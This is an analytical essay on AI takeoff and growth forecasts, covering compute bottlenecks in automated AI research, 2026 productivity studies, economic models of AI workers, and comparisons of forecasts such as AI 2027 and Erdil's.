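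Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff, finds a historical argument against a hard limit convincing. The ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude since modern AI research began, but neither input has become so scarce that adding the other was useless. He concludes that ρ should be above −0.2 in the simple version of the formula.

Under the equal-weights formula, a much lower value of ρ is hard to believe. A few years ago, leading companies had a hundredth of today's compute input. For a company with that much compute and today's staff, fifty times the labour would have sped up progress by only 1% if ρ were −1, but would have made it about 2.8 times as fast if ρ were −0.155. AI companies were competing fiercely for researchers at the time, which would have made little sense if extra labour had been almost worthless.

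Davidson is less sure that the argument works against a formula that counts near-frontier experiments instead of compute. As companies have bought more chips, they have also trained larger models, so the number of near-frontier experiments they could run has probably changed much less than their compute. History therefore provides no good test of a software-only takeoff, in which labour would grow a thousandfold while the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same.

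AI companies could run such a test on a smaller scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or using AI labour instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. Managers would be guessing, but they know their projects well.

### Does better software depend on bigger training runs?

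Beyond the shortage of experiments, Erdil argues that most important software innovations work only at large scale. If so, even a huge number of AI researchers couldn't keep software improving at its recent rate once training runs stopped growing.

The experiment behind the transformer comparison described earlier supports him. Extending its results to today's large models suggests that better methods have reduced the compute needed more than 20,000-fold. Two changes that help more as models grow, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, account for most of that reduction, and everything else contributed very little.

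Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of such dependence:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, better algorithms help until A also reaches 100, at which point capability is 10,000. After that, even a millionfold improvement in algorithms doesn't raise capability until the company gets more chips.

Actual software progress can't depend this much on scale. Epoch AI notes that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and attributes this largely to better data. AI researchers might produce such data without larger training runs, for example by building practice tasks with automatic checks. Companies have also tended to look for methods suited to the large runs they were planning. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies had no incentive to discover algorithms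 they lacked the compute to use. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would concentrate on the methods that worked best at that scale.

However, Anson Ho of Epoch AI suspects that large improvements of this kind are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already. He gives about a 15% chance to roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI has automated AI research. Redwood Research's essay on effective compute gives a median of about six orders of magnitude in the first year, equal to roughly five years of AI progress at the normal rate. Both forecasts allow for bottlenecks, so much of their disagreement must come from different guesses about how severe they would be.

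### When acceleration sustains itself

Software gets harder to improve as researchers use up the easier ideas. Progress can keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips only if each software improvement raises research output by more than the next improvement requires.

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a year, and each doubling also doubles research output. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, although physical limits would end the series sooner. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

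The difficulty exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the research needed for the next one by 2^β. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* uses an educated guess of 0.3 to 1 for β, which means each doubling takes between 23% and 100% more research than the last.

With chips fixed, a doubling of software efficiency probably won't double research output. It depends on what the company does with the gain. With equal weights, λ at 0.5 and ρ at −0.155, the formula gives these results:

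| What the company gets from doubled efficiency | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| Twice as many copies | 19% |
| The same number of copies, each twice as fast | 40% |
| The same copies with twice the research taste | 100% |

Extra copies don't meet even the lowest requirement of 23%. Faster copies do if β is below about 0.49, but the effect weakens as compute gets scarcer relative to labour. After the labour input has grown fiftyfold, doubling the speed again raises output by only 27%. Even so, if Erdil is right that AI workers will be only a little faster than people, that rules out one of the ways an acceleration could sustain itself.

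Research taste is more promising because it isn't limited by the number of chips in the same way. The AI Futures Project therefore expects improving taste to be the main cause of any software intelligence explosion. It describes a *taste-only singularity*, in which progress keeps getting faster even if compute and coding ability stop improving. This happens if each doubling of effective compute produces more than β doublings of research taste. About 38% of simulations with Lifland's values meet this condition.

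The table's last row may be too generous, though. Nobody knows whether doubling software efficiency would double taste or improve it by only a tenth. Taste also comes partly from seeing how earlier experiments turned out, so an AI researcher that could run only a limited number of experiments might improve slowly. What it had learned about today's models could also become less useful as the models changed.

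All of this assumes that AI already does the whole job. Until then, the tasks that only people can do slow research down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this period by separating two effects of better technology: AI gets more research done per unit of compute, and fewer tasks are left that only people can do. The model treats research tasks as complements, so being extremely good at one can't make up for neglecting another. Making AI more efficient at the tasks it already does therefore helps less and less, and research can keep accelerating only if the number of human tasks keeps falling. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training or experiments, so its results don't show that research would keep accelerating despite them.

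*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes a similar objection to forecasts that AI will eventually speed up research 2,000-fold. Amdahl's law says that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If even one part in a thousand stayed at human speed, the total speed-up could not exceed 1,000. The timelines behind *AI 2027* argue in reply that AI could choose much better experiments and so learn more from the same slow steps. The essay answers that this advanced skill will probably arrive well after the ability to carry experiments out. If so, the acceleration would start late, but the essay gives no strong reason to think it would then be weak. Its author also conceded in the comments that the argument from Amdahl's law relied mainly on a misunderstanding of how much of the research process AI would have mastered by each stage of the forecast.

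### METR's simpler model

METR's note, written by Thomas Kwa in February 2026, shows how much progress could speed up without a software-only takeoff. It has eight adjustable quantities, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out research taste. The main equation is:

growth in software = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human labour, C is compute, S is the current level of software efficiency, and *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. As *f* rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI does half the tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human attention, and if AI does 99%, each gets a hundred times as much. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute (α was the weight on compute in the CES formula, but it isn't here).

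Kwa puts labour's contribution at only 12% to 35% of the total. With his values, going from no automation to 99% would make research only 1.6 to 5 times as fast if staff and chips stayed the same. Yet most of his simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035, in large part because compute in the model grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Kwa notes that growth in compute affects research output more than growth in labour does.

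The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Labour's share has little effect on this date because labour and compute both grow quickly. The date depends more on how fast ideas get harder to find and on how much better AI has to become before it can take over more tasks.

Kwa sets ρ to 0 in the formula, so neither input ever becomes useless. He argues that the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10 to 100 times during the period he models, too little for the exact value of ρ to affect the results much. This argument is reasonable when the number of chips is also growing rapidly. The ratio would change much more at a company whose stock of chips hardly grew, so Kwa's model can't show whether a software-only takeoff would work.

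It does weaken the link between slow takeoff and long timelines. Even if Erdil is right about experiments, AI could still automate nearly all AI research in the early 2030s if companies kept buying chips at close to the recent rate. He expects such growth to slow sooner than Kwa does, because he thinks AI revenue will grow more slowly.

### What researchers measured in 2026

People already use AI for much of their programming, so researchers can check whether faster coding speeds up whole projects. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. They had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, and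 accounted for other trends by looking at colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed at that time.

A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with experience. Output across the company took ten months to nearly double, and by then AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. Under METR's formula, output would double if AI automated half of the work, so the share of code that AI writes greatly overstates how much of the job it does.

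The extra code also had to be reviewed. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and more of them approved changes without comment. Automated reviewers soon checked more of the code than people did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall, though this measure wouldn't capture problems that take years to appear.

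He and his colleagues were independent of the company, which only provided the data. But developers chose when to adopt AI, and the number of pull requests is a rough measure of useful work. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools, so an ordinary firm would probably gain less. And since its developers weren't training AI models, they didn't have to wait for large experiments. An AI company could gain less because of those waits, or more if its staff are better at using AI.

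Human code review has also become the constraint inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the company describes this as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic also reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold.

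The fourfold figure seems to conflict with Anthropic's later statement that AI had not doubled the pace of its development for any sustained period. A shortage of compute could explain part of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort and everything else stays fixed, four times as much labour makes research only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as fast. Staff may also have overestimated their gains. In METR's survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, but an earlier study that measured experienced programmers directly found that AI had slowed them down.

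Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to check whether AI progress has begun to sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency if training compute stays the same. They also assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so each percentage increase in efficiency has required an equal percentage increase in effort. Progress will therefore slow unless each one-point improvement in AI raises research effort by at least 15%, or additional people or chips make up the difference.

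Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, it has risen about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and the range in METR's survey would give only 2% to 4% per point.

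The threshold is just as uncertain as the estimate. Epoch AI's best guess is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, a one-point improvement would need to raise research effort by only about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed that threshold. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the threshold is higher than this calculation suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think that the benefit per point is rising, so an average since early 2025 could understate the newest models' effect.

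Even if measurements showed that progress had passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient. Total compute use falls to 50.5% of what it was, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Further improvements to the same process would then save almost no compute. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect AI to help most where it can check its results with small, quick tests, such as in making an existing model run faster. Finding a better design for new models takes larger and slower tests.

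This makes measurements of research taste more valuable than counts of code, but few exist. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions that people and Claude made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researcher 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was testing its own model, and a win rate doesn't show how much better the winning decisions were. Claude's choices would barely affect the pace of research if they usually saved an hour, but could matter more than all the extra code if they often saved a month of experiments.

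## From automated remote work to faster economic growth

Even if a shortage of compute stopped AI research from accelerating, the wider economy could still take off. The AI workers wouldn't have to be faster or smarter than people, as long as companies could build more of them.

### Workers that investment can build

Economists often describe an economy's output with a formula like this:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

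Y is output, L is labour, and K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment). A is productivity, which rises as people find better ways to do things. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23%, because there aren't enough people to use the new machines.

A country can double its machines by investing, but not its workforce. In the interview with Patel, Erdil says China's rapid growth came from accumulating capital, adopting new technology and probably educating its workers, without a huge increase in their number. With AI, he expects labour and capital to grow together.

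Suppose AI can do every job, and chips able to replace one worker cost *c* dollars. Spending a billion dollars on chips then adds a billion divided by *c* workers, so labour becomes another kind of capital. Once AI workers greatly outnumber people, doubling the stock of chips and all other equipment doubles output, however slowly the population grows.

### What a chip earns

Tamay Besiroglu uses a single chip, the H100, to make the argument. It costs about $30,000 and has roughly the computing power of a brain. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn an American wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. He concludes that the stock of AI workers could double in about a year.

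A chip also needs a server, space in a building and electricity. In this invented example, the chip and everything around it cost $50,000, and power and repairs cost $3,000 a year. If the chip replaces one person who earns $60,000 a year, it nets $57,000 a year and pays for itself in ten and a half months. If it replaces ten such people, it nets $597,000 a year and pays for itself in one month.

Earnings this high wouldn't last, because an extra worker is worth less when there aren't enough machines and buildings to go round. By the formula above, ten times as much labour with the same capital raises output fivefold and halves the wage:

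| Labour compared with today, same other capital | Yearly wage | Payback if a chip replaces one worker | Payback if it replaces ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | 10.5 months | 1 month |
| 10 times | $30,000 | 22 months | 2 months |
| 100 times | $15,000 | 50 months | 4 months |
| about 2,000 times | $6,000 | 17 years | 10.5 months |

The better chip also drives wages down sooner. If a country installs one chip for every human worker, and each chip does the work of one person, labour doubles and the wage falls to about $49,000. If each chip does the work of ten people, labour grows elevenfold and the wage falls to about $29,000, so the better chip brings in only six times as much income. Investors would then do better to build factories than more chips, and the extra factories would push wages back up.

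### How fast the whole economy could grow

A chip that pays for itself within a year doesn't make the economy double every year. People consume most of what they earn, and AI workers need other equipment too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, allow for both. They find that output would eventually grow by more than 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth, if

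c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the country invests. They put the cost of a brain's worth of chips at about $15,000. The country would then have to invest about 20% of its output, as Western countries have often done.

Their condition implies these growth rates for a country that invests 20%:

| Cost of chips to replace one worker | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
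|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 12 years |
| $50,000 | 13% | 6 years |
| $15,000 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| $7,500 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| $1,500 | 150% | 9 months |

So output could double every two years if an AI worker cost about $9,500, and every year if it cost about $2,700, even if AI were no smarter or faster than a person. But with the $50,000 chip in the earlier example, which paid for itself in under a year, output would grow only 13% a year. Besiroglu's one-year doubling time is therefore too short for the whole economy at the chip price he uses, unless people invest far more than 20% of output.

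Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that chips and other capital wear out at rates far below 30% a year. If a fifth of the chips and a twentieth of everything else needed replacing each year, growth of 30% would fall to about 15%. On the other hand, they hold the price of chips constant, although it has been falling for decades.

Automation also requires investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that some of this money comes from the wages workers save, and automation can remove that source. Automation sustains itself only once the people who own the machines and AI workers save enough of their income to fund more of it.

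This leaves out better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu cite work suggesting that doubling the resources devoted to research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If output is already proportional to capital, each doubling of the economy would take four-fifths as long as the one before. Growth would keep accelerating until it reached some limit that the formula doesn't include.

This theory explains much of history, including why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed. But no economy has ever been able to manufacture workers, so applying the theory to AI goes far beyond the evidence for it. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

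### If AI can do only remote work

These growth rates apply when AI can replace all labour, including manual work. In an essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett estimated what would happen if AI automated only remote work.

Barnett first asked GPT-4o to label the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it classed 34% of them as remote. Most jobs mix remote and non-remote tasks, and all five of the most important tasks were remote in only 13% of occupations. Dingel and Neiman's estimate is much higher: they found that 37% of jobs could be done entirely from home. Barnett suggests that they were asking what people could manage in a pandemic, when standards were lower.

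He then combined remote and physical work in the same kind of CES formula that the AI Futures Project uses for labour and compute. He set the share of remote work at 34% and assumed that half of the people displaced by AI would move to physical jobs. He multiplied the amount of remote work by 100 to 1,000, which would require tens of billions of digital workers.

The result depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. Barnett's pessimistic value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, since no amount of furniture helps a starving person. His optimistic value is 10. The table applies his formula and assumptions to these two values and several in between:

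| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the remote work | Output with 1,000 times the remote work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times today's | 1.9 times today's |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12 |
| 2 | 17 | 130 |
| 4 | 26 | 240 |
| 10 | 31 | 300 |

At 0.5, increasing remote work a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold adds almost nothing to output, so the cost, speed and number of AI workers hardly matter. Much of the gain comes from displaced people taking physical jobs. If none of them did, output would rise only about 1.5-fold.

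Barnett thinks a high elasticity is more likely and a tenfold rise in output probable. Part of his evidence is the pandemic, when about a third of American workers switched to working from home and output fell by only about 9%. But most of those workers kept doing much the same tasks, which shows that people can do many tasks remotely, not that remote tasks can replace physical ones. Barnett acknowledges this alternative explanation, but replies that it also implies a large effect, because AI could then take over more of the economy.

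His other evidence is a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled workers, which measures how easily employers can replace one with the other. Most estimates were between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias suggested about 4. These estimates come from ordinary labour markets, where the ratio of skilled to unskilled workers never changes a thousandfold. At an elasticity of 10, output would rise 300-fold with only a quarter more physical work. For that to happen, nearly everything people consumed would have to be something AI could make on a computer, which is hard to believe because people also consume food and housing. The lower half of the table is therefore a poor guide to such large changes, even if the elasticity is high today.

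A doubling of output over ten years would mean growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise would mean about 26%. Either rate would be extraordinary, but growth might not stay that fast once AI had taken over the remote work. In Erdil and Besiroglu's theory, growth keeps accelerating only if the inputs that investment can increase account for more than about 68% of output. At an elasticity of 1, capital accounts for about 30% and remote labour for another 24% to 32%, depending on whether it is measured by Barnett's share of tasks or Dingel and Neiman's share of wages. The total is 54% to 62%, slightly below the threshold. Automating remote work would then cause a large burst of growth, which would fade unless robots also took over some of the physical work.

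They might do so fairly soon, since AI workers could help to design the robots. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over more tasks as data and capital accumulate. In this model, a low elasticity of substitution between labour and capital today doesn't rule out explosive growth later, because the set of tasks that need people keeps shrinking.

### Broad automation or research first?

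Erdil and Barnett argue in their essay for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy rather than from research. They estimate that research and development, public and private, has accounted for only about 20% of American labour productivity growth since 1988. They also estimate that a 1% increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% increase in research does. Even if research accounted for all productivity growth, a 1% increase in it would raise output only half as much as a 1% increase in labour.

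In the discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one reader objected that curing diseases and slowing ageing would be worth more than any amount of office work. Barnett replied that he was claiming only that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour in general. He said he wasn't ranking technology below other things, and that technology also depends on equipment, infrastructure and ordinary labour.

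That claim is about totals, and it doesn't show where the first AI workers would add the most to output. Erdil and Barnett say the economy spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Increasing research by 1% therefore takes about a twentieth as many workers as increasing all labour by 1%, but it has a fifth of the effect on output. By these figures, an extra worker in research eventually adds about four times as much to output as an extra worker elsewhere. The true ratio is probably lower, because researchers also need laboratories and equipment.

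Companies may still put most AI workers in ordinary jobs, because rivals can copy an invention and the inventor captures only part of its value. AI research is partly an exception, since a company that improves its own models can keep the improvements secret and use them at once. This strengthens the case for expecting AI research to be automated early, but not research in general. Erdil and Barnett's example is medical science, where they judged that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of fourteen typical tasks. Many of the others involve handling tissue samples or toxic materials, which AI researchers don't have to do.

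Those who expect AI research to be automated first think this would then drive the automation of other work through a software feedback loop. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes this loop. Davidson (2025) gives a 60% chance that such an explosion would pack more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that it would pack in more than ten.

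In the growth formula, better software reduces *c*, the cost of an AI worker. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* compares these efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. They also let the same chips run more AI workers in the rest of the economy. If software became a thousand times more efficient, a country's existing chips could do a thousand times as much work.

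The economy would still have the same factories, roads and power stations. Under the formula at the start of this section, a thousand times as much labour of every kind would raise output 126-fold, but the formula uses an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of 1. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would reduce the gain to about 13-fold. That would still transform the economy, but most of the extra labour would have too little equipment to work with. A software explosion could therefore start a boom, but investors would have to build much more physical capital before the economy got most of the benefit.

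### Growth without an intelligence explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu, who have since founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, think the building will account for most of what happens. Besiroglu says that calling the coming change an intelligence explosion is like calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion. Mechanical power increased enormously, but farming, transport, finance, law and cities also changed, and each change supported the others.

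Erdil's example is the light bulb. The basic idea of heating something until it glows was simple. Edison spent a long time testing filaments to find one that lasted and didn't waste too much energy as heat. American homes in 1880 had no electricity, so he also had to build power stations and run lines to houses. A much cleverer Edison might have tested fewer filaments, but he would still have had to build the power stations and lines.

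Patel suggests that AI might skip most of the existing economy by building a city of robot factories in the desert, where robots make more robots. Erdil finds this more plausible than a software-only takeoff, but doubts it would be the fastest way to grow. Chip factories rely on suppliers worldwide, and an isolated city would have to reproduce many of them. Wide use of AI would also generate data for training better systems. Erdil expects growth to vary mainly between countries, because their regulations differ.

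Some economists doubt that people would want so much more output, or that a haircut or a flight could get much better. Besiroglu notes that world output per person is only about $10,000 a year, while some people happily spend millions, and that most growth since the Industrial Revolution has come from new kinds of product. Erdil adds that the objection would also apply to ordinary 3% annual growth if it went on long enough, but economists don't usually raise it there.

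### What more intelligence can't speed up

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models how much faster a research field would advance if machines became far better at the tasks they already do, and how much faster if they took over more of the tasks that people do. The model holds researchers' wages and the price of machines constant.

In his main example, people start with half of the research tasks, and machines account for a third of research spending. Tasks combine by a harmonic mean, so the slowest ones count most. This is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5. If machines become *m* times as productive, and people keep a fraction *h* of the tasks they do now, then

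speed-up = 1 / [(2 − h)/(3√m) + 2h/3]²

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than now | 10 times better | 100 times better | Infinitely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| 100% | 2.25 | 22 | 225 | no limit |

Even infinitely good machines would only slightly more than double the rate of progress if they took over no new tasks. That gain would fall to 44% if AI did half of the tasks machines already do and the rest depended on things like microscopes and buildings. For a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over at least half of what researchers do now, however intelligent it is. Past that point, more intelligence makes a large difference. When AI does 90% of people's tasks, making machines 100 times better speeds up progress about thirtyfold.

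Jones takes the harmonic mean from a study of hundreds of fields. The study estimated the strength of bottlenecks from differences between members of research teams, not from changes in machines. He adds that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. For AI research, an elasticity of 0.5 looks too low, given how hard AI companies have competed for researchers. Jones expects much larger gains in mathematics and software than in drug development or particle physics.

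Even fast progress in many fields may not produce fast economic growth. Jones calls this a double bottleneck, because the slowest tasks hold back each field and the slowest fields hold back the economy. Smaller gains would still add up. If the 44% speed-up applied to productivity growth, raising it from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would grow about fiftyfold over 150 years.

Other economists call such bottlenecks weak links. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) estimates that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. Each task therefore improves faster once it is automated, but the tasks people still do hold back total output. Markus' Academy's summary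 of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that automation accounts for about half of past growth.

Their forecasts depend heavily on when AI takes over the remaining tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a figure from their paper in which output is only 4% higher by 2040. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in their fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. All of them accept that weak links exist, so this part of the disagreement is about timing.

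Whether a weak link could hold growth back for ever is a separate question. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if either output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task does too, or each extra unit of the task becomes ever more valuable. If compute is limited, people could keep doing such a task because automating it costs too much. With unlimited compute, they would keep doing it only if no amount of compute could automate it. That may be true of jobs that customers want a human to do, but it seems unlikely for laying bricks or repairing pipes.

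The time construction takes would slow growth even if robots did all the work. If investments take an average of two years to start producing, growth that would otherwise be 30% falls to about 21%. AI workers that cost a tenth as much would raise growth to 150% without the delay, but only to about 65% with it. This effect looks larger than Erdil and Besiroglu find, since they conclude that delays of a few years between spending money and getting new capital reduce growth only slightly. Better planning could shorten some of the delay, but concrete would still take time to set and ships to cross oceans.

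Energy is another constraint. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Running one for each of America's 165 million workers would take about 230 gigawatts, close to half of the country's average electricity use. This would make a doubling every year much harder, because the power supply would have to grow almost as fast as the number of chips. It wouldn't stop growth, since newer chips do more work for the same power and companies can build power stations.

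Erdil considers regulation the strongest argument against explosive growth. Governments can sometimes agree to leave a technology alone, as they have by keeping human cloning off the market almost everywhere. He thinks a 10% to 20% chance of global rules slowing AI enough to prevent explosive growth is reasonable. But cloning would never have made any country much richer or stronger. If one large country allowed AI workers and grew by 30% a year while the rest grew by 3%, its economy would grow more than tenfold relative to theirs within eleven years, and the others would be under great pressure to allow them too.

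## What leading forecasts assume and how they have fared

In April 2025, Erdil expected AI to take over all remote work around 2045. The same month, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company in March 2027. By that December, the AI is far better than the best people at every kind of mental work, a level the scenario calls superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo was the lead author, and Lifland was a coauthor.

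Three earlier forecasts shaped the debate. Davidson's compute-centric model, from 2023, estimates the compute needed to train human-level AI, starting from the brain, and then how AI would speed up research as it took over more of the tasks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*, also from 2024, that what he calls powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026.

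| Forecast | Ability | Speed compared with people | Copies | Compute | Date | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil (2025) | Every remote job | Not much faster on most tasks | Enough to rival the human workforce | At least a brain's worth per worker | Median about 2045 | Fast growth through broad automation; 10% chance of a tenfold software-only acceleration within a decade |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | The company's best programmer | 30 times | 30 per human researcher | 5% of the company's | March 2027 | Superintelligence in about a year |
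| AI Futures Model (2025–26) | All the company's programming | No minimum | Enough to replace its programmers | 5% of the company's | Late 2029 to mid-2032, later revised to November 2027 to January 2030 | Lifland: 30% chance of superintelligence within a year, 60% within three |
| Davidson's model (2023) | All mental tasks | No fixed speed | As many as compute allows | Depends on the task | 2040 | 65% chance of a software-only takeoff |
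| Aschenbrenner (2024) | An expert AI researcher | About 5 times, soon 10 to 100 | Equivalent to perhaps 100 million people | Chips for running AI | 2027 | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less |
| Amodei (2024) | Better than a Nobel winner in most fields | 10 to 100 times | Millions | The chips that trained it | As early as 2026 | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years |

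Erdil's date is for when AI can do the last remote job, while *AI 2027* starts with the automation of programming at a single company. Those two events could conceivably be 18 years apart, but the forecasts conflict over what happens in between, because in *AI 2027* superintelligence arrives nine months after the programming milestone.

### What counts as a superhuman coder

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the milestone as the point when a company can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. A company with 1,000 researchers could then run 30,000 agents, which could do as much coding as 900,000 copies of that programmer.

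The 30 measures task speed rather than thinking speed, and excludes time spent waiting for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland give more detail on the next milestone, an AI that can do all of a researcher's job. They expect the leading company to have about ten million H100-equivalents in 2027. They think 5% of those chips could run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens per second, which they treat as 50,000 agents working at 30 times the speed of the best people. That comes to a third of an H100 for each human-speed worker, within a factor of about three of Erdil's estimate for a brain.

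A speed of 400 tokens per second no longer looks ambitious, since OpenAI claims up to 750 for its Ultrafast service. Using such speeds to finish work 30 times faster is harder.

The definition includes speed, so an AI that did all of a company's programming at human speed wouldn't count as a superhuman coder. The company could stop employing programmers a year or two before it had one. The definition therefore allows for the slow first phase that Erdil expects, but that phase would come before the forecast date.

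The AI Futures Project dropped the speed condition when it rebuilt its model in December 2025. The new milestone, the Automated Coder, only has to get as much coding done as the company's programmers would without AI. It can still use 5% of the company's compute, which is generous. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it employed 2,000 programmers, an Automated Coder there could use more than 40 chips to replace each of them, which by Erdil's estimate is the computing power of 40 brains.

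In his August 2026 forecast, Kokotajlo assumed that AI would be making programmers about 20 times as fast by the time an Automated Coder arrived. The full model's median was 32 times.

### From fast coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the rest of the takeoff into three steps. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need with no AI help and no additional compute, then how much AI would speed up the work. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it.

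| Milestone | Median date if the first comes in March 2027 | Progress multiplier | Human-only research needed for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

The first multiplier is only 5 because coding is just one part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would go about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and choose what to run next. Most of the gain would come from using chips better. For example, a company could give all its chips to its most promising project for a while, because programmers would no longer need long breaks between experiments to write code.

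To get the multiplier of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with AI researchers who work 30 times faster than people but have the same chips, and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour they work. From small, informal surveys, they guess that human researchers at leading companies would work at 40% of their normal pace with a tenth of the compute. Extrapolating to a thirtieth gives 22%, so being 30 times faster speeds up progress about sevenfold. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by 3, and making them all as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then roughly halve the total, to 26, because the AI researchers would think too much alike.

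This calculation shows how much Erdil's claim about speed would matter. If the AI researchers were only five times as fast as people, the same reasoning would give a factor of about 2.6 instead of 7, and the multiplier would fall from 26 to about 10. At human speed, the multiplier would be about 4. AI research would still go much faster than today, but mostly because of the number and quality of the AI researchers.

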